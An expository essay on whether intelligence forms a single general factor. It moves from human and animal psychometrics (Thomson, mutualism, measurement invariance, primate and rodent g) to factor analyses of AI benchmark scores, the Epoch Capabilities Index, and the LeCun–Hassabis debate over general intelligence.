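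Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's account. Some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although one would expect them to use few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look similar, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, but if abilities draw on overlapping samples of bonds, the damage should affect other abilities too. These objections count against a simple version of the theory, in which broad tests use many bonds and similar tests share most of theirs.

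Van der Maas and colleagues propose a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use short-term memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake. If a region's clearer lakes also have more fish and more kinds of plant, biologists need not explain this with a general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

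Their model borrows an equation from population biology. Each ability *x*ᵢ grows at a rate *a*ᵢ towards a limit *K*ᵢ, and gets extra growth from the other abilities according to weights *M*ᵢⱼ:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the other abilities. The final abilities correlate even if the limits are independent of one another. They can still correlate when some pairs of abilities do not help each other or compete for time.

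All three mechanisms can produce the four-test example exactly:

| Mechanism | Assumption | Correlation between any two tests |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Each test correlates at 0.71 with it | 0.5 |
| Overlapping bonds | Each pair of tests shares half of the bonds that each uses | 0.5 |
| Mutualism | Each ability gains 0.16 times the level of each of the other three, and the limits are independent and equally variable | 0.5 |

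A researcher with only the correlations would extract the same component, explaining the same 62.5 per cent of the variance, from all three populations. Choosing between the mechanisms requires other evidence, such as how abilities change as children grow, or whether improving one ability improves the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore distinguish g as a statistical summary, which they regard as well established, from g as a psychological or biological cause, which is much more controversial.

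If g reflects one quantity in people, such as processing speed, we could at least ask how much of it a machine has. If Thomson or van der Maas is right, there may be no such quantity to measure. The correlations would come from the way human abilities overlap or develop, and the abilities of a machine built differently might not overlap or develop that way.

### Gould's and Gardner's objections

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. A chart on the website Skepticality (1999) summarises his view of g as "Reified Abstraction". Part of his case was the mathematical point that a set of correlations does not determine one correct set of factors, because an analyst can rotate the axes and describe the same data differently.

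Suppose a battery has two verbal tests and two spatial ones. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. The first component gives all four tests equal weight and accounts for 55 per cent of the variance. The second contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones and accounts for 25 per cent. An analyst could instead rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that one mainly represents the verbal tests and the other the spatial tests. Together they still account for 80 per cent of the variance, but neither is a general component.

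Psychometricians reply that the general factor, g, reappears one level up, as a summary of how the narrower abilities correlate. In this example, people with high verbal ability still tend to have high spatial ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in a strict factor analysis. Most current models of human intelligence have this kind of hierarchy. Burkart and colleagues say that researchers widely accept g because of John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. They add that g predicts school achievement, job performance and survival better than specific abilities do on their own.

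This is a good answer to the argument about rotation but a weaker answer to the charge of reification, because a summary can predict a great deal without being one thing. National income, for example, predicts life expectancy, but it is the total of many activities. Similarly, g would still predict how well people do at school if it summarized many abilities that help each other grow.

The psychologist Howard Gardner objected to the list of abilities, and in *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. He pointed to prodigies and to people with brain damage who lose one ability and keep others. Psychometricians reply that his linguistic, logical and spatial intelligences correlate with one another, and that some of the others are better described as talents. Uneven ability is also compatible with a general factor that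 accounts for less than half of the variance.

Gardner's objection still has some force, because a general factor can summarise only what the tests cover. Burkart and colleagues note that human test batteries typically leave out social cognition, and that psychologists poorly understand how it relates to general ability. They describe a study that gave 105 two-year-olds both physical and social tasks. It found separate spatial, physical and social factors, and no evidence of g. This is one study of very young children, and including social tasks does not explain why the spatial and physical tasks also separated. But it illustrates how much the case for a general factor can depend on the choice of tests.

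### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score shows where a person stands in a reference group, usually people of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample, set the average score at 100, and usually set the standard deviation at 15. On that scale, a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and higher than about 98 per cent of the group. If everyone became much better at the tests, the makers would reset the average to 100.

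On this definition, an IQ of 160 corresponds to about one person in 32,000, and 200 to about one in 76 billion, more people than are alive. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a normal curve that far out, one person in a number with more than 780 digits would reach it. No group of people could contain such a person, so "an IQ of 1,000" has no meaning as a position in a group, which is the only meaning IQ has.

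An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning even under the older definition of IQ, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with that score would have a mental age of 100, but people do not keep getting better at the tests until they are 100. Counting correct answers gives a definite number, but if a machine answers everything correctly, the test cannot measure any ability it has beyond that.

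The g factor is relative to a population too. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls it "populational" because it describes a sample, not how general any one agent is. An ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to g, because it produces no differences in scores. Nearly all adults can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle, so a test of this would barely affect a factor analysis, even though engineers found it very hard to build machines that could do it.

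### Measurement invariance

Comparing two groups on a test makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and a test has it if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to. A word problem in English that is used to test arithmetic lacks this property for English and Japanese children, because a Japanese child who is just as good at arithmetic may not understand the question.

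The usual model of a test question is *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *X* is the score on the question, *ξ* is the underlying trait, *ε* is noise, *α* is a baseline, and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Researchers estimate *α* and *λ* separately in each group. If the loadings differ, the same score may reflect different amounts of the trait, or something else.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, applied this check to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. For one item, respondents rate how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In people, the item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in the answers.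 In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure the model's personality, either because the item works differently for GPT-4 or because open-mindedness is not a meaningful trait for it.

This experiment concerns personality, not intelligence. It also treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable. Eighteen items had to be left out because the model answered each one the same way every time. The experiment shows that researchers have to check invariance before they rely on it, but given these limits, it does not show that every intelligence test fails for every machine.

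There are also good reasons to expect intelligence tests to fail the check. Repeating digits backwards is a useful test for people because it strains working memory, and people with good working memory tend to reason well. A short computer program can reverse a million digits, but nobody would infer from this that it reasons well. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds that developers who know what kinds of tasks human tests contain can solve the abstract problem themselves and write the solution into a program.

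A machine's correct answers are still correct when invariance fails. If a model answers 90 per cent of the questions on a law exam, it can answer questions like those, and Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing its results with people's can be informative. The problem is inferring that the model also has the untested abilities that a person with the same score would probably have. A person who passes the bar exam probably knows not to invent a precedent, but the exam does not test this directly, and a model may pass without having learned it. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

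### General intelligence in other animals

People compared species long before intelligence tests existed. *From the chain of being to the ladder of creation* describes how scholars once placed all species in a single fixed series, and how late eighteenth-century writers turned the series into a history of progress towards the human form. Some people also used the series to rank human races. The idea survived in psychology. In 1958 the influential psychologist Harry Harlow wrote that animals' abilities on learning problems would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale".

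In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that the single scale of animal intelligence was a relic of Aristotle's ladder of nature and had no basis in evolution. Dewey (2007) illustrates this with the series rat, cat, monkey, human. The series suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, but no cat descended from a rat and no human from a chimpanzee. Each species has evolved separately for millions of years, so we have no reason to expect their mental capacities to form a smooth progression. The psychologist Gary Greenberg defended a modified scale, arguing that evolution can produce greater complexity and that psychologists could usefully arrange animals by levels of organisation.

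Species with separate evolutionary histories, as in Kelly's circular family tree, could still be ranked by intelligence, so researchers have to test for a general ability. They can look for a general factor in the differences among individuals of one species, or in the differences among the average performances of several species. Burkart and colleagues call the first factor g and the second G.

The evidence for general intelligence within a species is best for rodents. Researchers typically give mice a set of tasks, such as learning to avoid danger, telling odours apart and finding a way through a maze. Burkart and colleagues report that a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in their scores. This factor also predicts how well mice do on separate reasoning tests, and training their working memory raises it.

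The primate studies that they review have less consistent results:

| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | General factor, 48% of variance |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 | General factor |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors, no evidence of g |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | General factor, about half heritable |
| 99 animals from seven primate species | 17 | No evidence of g or G |
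| 24 groups of primate species | 9 | G, strongly correlated with brain size |
| 62 primate species | 5 kinds of behaviour | G, 65% of variance |

The two chimpanzee studies used versions of the same battery and reached different conclusions, so the result seems to depend on the exact tasks and statistical method. Many of the samples are also small. Burkart and colleagues themselves say that animal studies tend to have too few subjects, too narrow a range of tasks, or both.

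The results for G come closest to an empirical ladder of species, at least among primates. In the study of 24 groups, a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. However, measurement invariance is again a problem, because a species can do badly on a task if it cannot see the objects well, cannot handle the apparatus or is not interested in the reward. The study of 62 species counted reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and deception, so it needed no apparatus but depended on what observers noticed and published.

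A correlation among species may also have a different cause from a correlation among individuals. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, the study of tamarins, warned that the correlations across primate species might not come from shared mechanisms like those behind human g. Two traits can be correlated at one level and not at another. For example, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

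Several commentaries on the review questioned the inference from correlations to a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argued that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) made a similar point in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* and raised concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability. Burkart and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by saying that researchers still need to validate an animal g, particularly in primates, before interpreting it as general intelligence. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) criticized the review for relying too heavily on mammals.

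Later studies have found the pattern in more species but have not settled its cause. Flaim and Blaisdell report a general structure in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until researchers validate it. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that estimates of g vary with the combination of tasks, and that several tasks may simply rely on the same process, such as associative learning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that associative learning may matter more to animals' scores, while people are more likely to look for rules. If so, the general factor in mice and the general factor in people could measure different things.

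### From human correlations to other minds

Correlations among human abilities make it easier to rank people. Suppose two assessors combine the four tests from the earlier example, and one triples the weight of the first test while the other triples the weight of the last. If all the tests correlate with one another at 0.5, the two composite scores will correlate at about 0.92, so the assessors will mostly agree on the ranking. If the tests did not correlate at all, the composite scores would correlate at about 0.67.

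That agreement depends on the correlations, which hold for the population in which they were measured. On a graph of people's vocabulary against their arithmetic, the points form a cloud that slopes upward. A pocket calculator would appear far outside the cloud, with superb arithmetic and no vocabulary. This does not contradict the human correlation, because the calculator was never part of the population, but the two assessors could disagree completely about where it ranks. The human g factor therefore supports a rough ordering of people on the abilities that tests cover, but not a ranking of all possible minds. Researchers can also run a factor analysis on a population of AI models, but a general factor found there would describe how those models differ from one another and would not by itself put them on a common scale with people.

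## Whether AI test scores reflect one general ability

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, learn by predicting text and can then attempt many kinds of task. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A researcher can treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then look for a general factor as psychologists do in people. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possible results of such an analysis. Each benchmark might measure an ability unrelated to the others, or one ability might account for everything the benchmarks have in common.

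### Factor studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). They warn that the statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51.

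*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor across 12 tests in a sample of 591 models, chosen by removing near-copies from 3,862 models in a public repository. The paper called this factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, because the scores might reflect what the models had learned more than how well they solve new problems. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions were enough to predict performance on other tasks. For example, simpler benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

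Four studies from 2026 also found a dominant first factor:

- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though only 19 models had taken all five tests in the main analysis.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.
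- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard. It covered 421 model configurations, of which 96 had scores on all 12 tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, about 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors, 72% of shared variance |
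| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component, 79% |

Kearns's percentage leaves out the variance specific to each test, so it would be lower if he had calculated it as the others did. Even so, the first factor usually explains more of the variance in these samples than the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people. The studies rule out the idea that each benchmark measures something unrelated to the others.

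Studies agree less about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the three factors found by Burnell and colleagues with the single factor found by Ilić and Gignac, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too few abilities. Zhu mentions another study that extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the rule for when to stop extracting factors.

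*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a more varied set of tests, including video questions, computer use and a factory-building game. The first component captures only about half of the variance, perhaps because the tests are more varied. All its weights are positive, so it still looks like a general factor. The true share may be even lower, because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

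### Why a large first factor is easy to obtain

Pooling weak and strong models can produce a large general factor by itself. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and half are new. On each of ten tests, the old models average 30 per cent and the new ones 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. Suppose also that the tests are uncorrelated within each group. In the pooled sample, any two tests still correlate at about 0.96, and the first component explains about 97 per cent of the variance.

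Among children aged six to twelve, reading scores correlate strongly with arithmetic scores because the older children are better at both. This correlation doesn't show that reading and arithmetic are one ability. Psychologists avoid the problem by comparing children of the same age. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with benchmarks that have few scores spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

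Correlations are also higher between tests that resemble each other. In Kearns's data, scores on two sets of questions about items in structured lists correlate at 0.93, while scores on questions about sport and a logic puzzle about liars correlate at 0.11. If a leaderboard consisted mainly of similar exam questions, its general factor would partly reflect skill at answering exam questions.

This explanation does not account for the whole pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Zhu's leaderboard includes academic tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and four benchmarks that imitate paid work. The work benchmarks correlate almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other, and they do not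 form a separate factor. But developers want their models to do well on all of these tasks, and a general factor across them may not extend to tasks on which nobody has tried to improve the models.

### An ability or a record of resources

Newer models are usually trained with more data, more computing power and better methods than older ones. These advantages raise many scores at once, so the general factor might mainly reflect how much a developer spent. Kearns, who argues for a version of this view, finds that the dominant factor tracks a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and calls a separate general ability illusory.

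Researchers can check how much of the factor survives when they statistically remove differences in size or release date:

| Study | Difference removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
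| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Kearns's correlation between test scores is still 0.48 after adjusting for model size, about as high as the average among people, which Ilić and Gignac put at 0.45 to 0.50. Models that do better than expected for their size on one test therefore tend to do so on others.

Kearns's results also only partly support his conclusion. Parameter count accounts for only about 47 per cent of the variance in his dominant factor. When he adds size to the analysis and changes how it treats scores near the top and bottom of their range, the dominant factor splits into three, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But the change in the treatment of scores produces almost the same three factors without size, so adding size cannot explain the split. His factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor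 could reappear one level up, as g does in hierarchical models of human ability.

But a correlation that remains after these adjustments need not reflect a single ability. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the quality of their data and in their later training, and either difference could raise many scores together. If extra computing power gives a model a real general ability, adjusting for size or date can also remove part of that ability from the results. Zhu makes this point about release date, which tracks real progress as well as time.

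Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, so the fall could easily be chance. Krakauer also removes the general factor from the scores and treats negative correlations between the remainders as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath it. These correlations average −0.24. However, removing an equally weighted average from five tests would force an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like, because the remainders must sum to zero. The differences between pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level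 science correlate at −0.80.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but the abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them from a shared budget. That shared budget is another explanation for correlated scores, in addition to those psychologists have offered for g in people.

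The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not regard it as strong evidence.

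Burnell and colleagues found a sharper contrast in models given extra training in following instructions, which scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Developers can therefore apparently improve one ability at the expense of another, although most users have little need for text prediction.

Zhu tested whether extra factors improve prediction by holding back one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. On the four work benchmarks, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The extra factors seem to carry some information, but a single number already provides most of what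 is needed to predict a model's score on a similar test.

A direct way to test whether scores reflect one general ability would be to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much it improves at others. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers did not prepare them for. It adds that outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

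### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) sets out the method. It addresses a practical problem: strong models soon get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, while older models have never been tested on new ones. According to Zhu, the original version linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models.

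The method gives every model a capability *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose that three models have taken two benchmarks, with one score missing, and that both slopes are 1:

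| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 12% |
| Model Q | 88% | 50% |
| Model R | Not tested | 88% |

If P has a capability of 0, X has a difficulty of 0. P's score of 12 per cent on Y means Y has a difficulty of 2. Q scores 50 per cent on Y, so its capability is also 2, which correctly predicts its score of 88 per cent on X. R's score on Y gives it a capability of 4. The method can now compare P with R, and predicts that R would score about 98 per cent on X.

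Only differences between the numbers affect these predictions, so the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). If P and Q were those two models, R would be at 170.

On this scale, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8. A later Epoch AI table puts o1, released in December 2024, at 142.7 (90 per cent interval 140.9 to 143.7). GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before they answer.

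The order of these models is better supported than the sizes of the gaps between them. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine its intervals. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would make Astra's lead the larger one, yet predict exactly the same scores. In Stevens's terms, the data support an ordinal scale, and the choice of curve makes it an interval scale.

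Epoch AI reports that the index reproduces models' individual benchmark scores very well, which is evidence for a single ability. Having an index is not enough by itself, because the method would produce a number for each model even if the benchmarks had little in common. The set of tests also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index had seven new benchmarks.

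A model's score can also vary with how much computing time it uses to answer. On its own composite index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. The trained model is the same at both settings, so the 14-point difference comes from extra computing time alone.

### Uneven abilities on a shared trend

Raw percentages cannot show how uneven a model's abilities are, because the same percentage means different things on different tests. Guessing is one reason. Kearns's puzzles each have between 2 and 19 possible answers. If a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, a score of 60 per cent means it knows about 20 per cent of the answers when there are 2 to choose from and about 58 per cent when there are 19.

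Another reason is that tests differ in difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an expert in the field scores about 81 per cent. The best model scores about the same on the chemistry questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but the expert baseline there is only 43 per cent. A score of 81 per cent is therefore typical of an expert on GPQA Diamond and almost twice the expert baseline on WMDP chemistry. Using a human baseline for each test solves part of this problem, but the baseline depends on who is tested. Skilled people from outside the field score about 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly below what guessing would produce.

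GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven a current model can be compared with people, because it outscores an ordinary adult on one test and does worse on another. The first is Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, its hardest part, which consists of research-level problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Epoch AI later corrected the problem set, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 problems in the new version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). An ordinary adult would score close to zero. The second test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Astra 62.7 per cent on it in its standard setup.

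The unevenness depends partly on the software around the model. When Astra used features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working context, its score on the interactive puzzles rose to 99.9 per cent. A weakness on a test may disappear, then, without new training. Other gaps have lasted longer. MirrorCode tests whether a model can rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and can allow it weeks to do so. In July 2026, before Astra's release, the best score was 56 per cent.

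An uneven profile is compatible with a strong general factor, because a strength or weakness that all the models share does not affect the factor. Suppose three models and a person have these scores:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 94% | 14% |
| Model 3 | 98% | 18% |
| Person | 50% | 95% |

Among the models, the two tests correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model scores far higher than the person on Test A and far lower on Test B.

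Individual models can also depart from the shared trend. In Zhu's data, the first component leaves about 21 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a model's score on an average test typically differs from the component's prediction by about 0.45 of a standard deviation. When two models have similar overall scores, the lower-scoring one can therefore do better on many tests.

The person in the table has no definite place on an index fitted to the models. The person ranks below the weakest model on Test A and above the strongest on Test B, so no single capability number can reproduce both results. Real tests create the same conflict, since most people do very well on some visual puzzles that many models fail but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions.

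To place people on an index, researchers need them to answer the same questions as the models. Many benchmarks have thousands of questions, which is too many for most volunteers. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* uses the scores of 591 models to shorten three popular benchmarks to about 60 questions each, partly so that people and models can be compared. Even with shared questions, the comparison needs measurement invariance, because without it a person's place on the scale depends on which questions the researchers kept.

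## What "general" intelligence means

A general factor in test scores describes how members of a group differ, so it does not show how general any one member's intelligence is. In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether even the human mind is general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

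### Whether people only seem general

LeCun objects to people using "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, attributes the illusion to our inability to see our own blind spots. We judge our range by the problems that occur to us, so we never count the problems we cannot conceive of as failures.

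This explains why people would feel general even if they were not. But a mind without blind spots would feel the same way, so the feeling is not evidence for either side. The evidence has to come from particular tasks, and LeCun's favourite example is chess. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess. On the podcast, he said we lose because our memory is too small for us to search through many sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is not "objectively good at chess", only good compared with other people.

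Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people could have invented chess in the first place, along with everything from "science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Losing to a gadget at chess shows a limit on how well people do one task, whereas Hassabis's examples show how many kinds of task they can take up. These are different, because a mind could take up an enormous range of tasks and be mediocre at all of them. To show that the human range is narrow, LeCun needs examples of tasks people can't do at all, and chess isn't one. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which other animals do far better than people, but some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo.

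Hassabis also accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Goldfeder and colleagues take universal intelligence to mean the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could generate, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They reply that people have neither ability.

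LeCun told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, but said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about human minds. If his argument succeeds, it rules out human generality as a description of the goal, but gives no reason to doubt that machines could outperform us.

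### Counting the problems that people cannot solve

LeCun has also supported his view with a counting argument about vision. He supposes that the eye sends the brain a million signals, each either on or off, and that the brain has to learn a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern. He then compares the number of possible rules with the number a brain could learn.

Two signals can form four patterns, and a rule can answer yes or no to each one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three signals give eight patterns and 256 rules. In general, *n* signals give 2^*n* patterns and 2^(2^*n*) rules. A million signals give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of rules is 2 raised to that power, though at least one transcript of the argument gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of rules as well.

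Suppose, generously, that a brain has 10^15 connections and that each stores 32 bits. The brain can then be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^16) states, each of which produces one rule. That exponent has 17 digits, while the exponent for the number of all possible rules has 301,030. LeCun is therefore right that we can learn only a tiny fraction of the rules, and no plausible change to the estimate would alter that conclusion.

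But the same calculation applies to every physical system. A data centre with a million times the brain's memory would add six digits to the exponent. The argument therefore shows that nothing is general in the sense of being able to learn every rule, but not that people are more specialised than any other mind.

Almost all the rules that we cannot learn are also lists of arbitrary answers. A rule for recognising cats gives the same answer to two pictures that differ in one dot, whereas a typical rule out of the 2^(2^1,000,000) gives them unrelated answers and can be described only by listing its answer to every pattern. LeCun makes a related point in LeCun and Manyika, that almost everything will count as random under any measure of complexity. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of 0s and 1s have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few descriptions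 that short.

LeCun treats the rarity of simple things as a reason to deny that any system can be general, but that rarity also weakens his counting argument. If almost every rule is random, then failing to learn almost every rule mostly means failing to memorise random tables, which hardly anyone's goals require. A better test of human generality would be the share of *patterned* problems that people can learn to solve, which his count does not provide.

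### The no-free-lunch theorems

LeCun's side of the dispute also relies on results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The one that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about search. A searcher wants to find a good point among a finite number of points, each of which has one of a finite number of values. The theorem says that for any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never check the same point twice,

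Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *f* is a function that assigns a value to every point, *m* is the number of points checked, and *d* is one possible sequence of the *m* values found. Both sums run over every possible function *f*. So if all functions are equally likely, both methods are equally likely to find any given sequence of values, and any score calculated from those values has the same average for both. A method that moves towards better values then does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

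Wolpert had proved a companion result for learning. If every possible rule connecting cases with answers is equally likely, any two learning methods have the same expected error on cases outside their training examples.

Suppose, for example, that each of three days is either wet or dry, and two forecasters see the first two days and predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as on the second day, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each is right for four of the eight possible sequences, so if all eight are equally likely, the forecasters are equally good. But if each day has an 80 per cent chance of having the same weather as the day before, the first forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent.

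The theorems are about the first situation, but our world is more like the second. Water that was wet yesterday is wet today, and an object seen from the left looks much as it did from the front. On a vast range of real problems, a learner that expects such regularities will beat one that doesn't. It will do worse on problems that lack those regularities, but it may never encounter such a problem.

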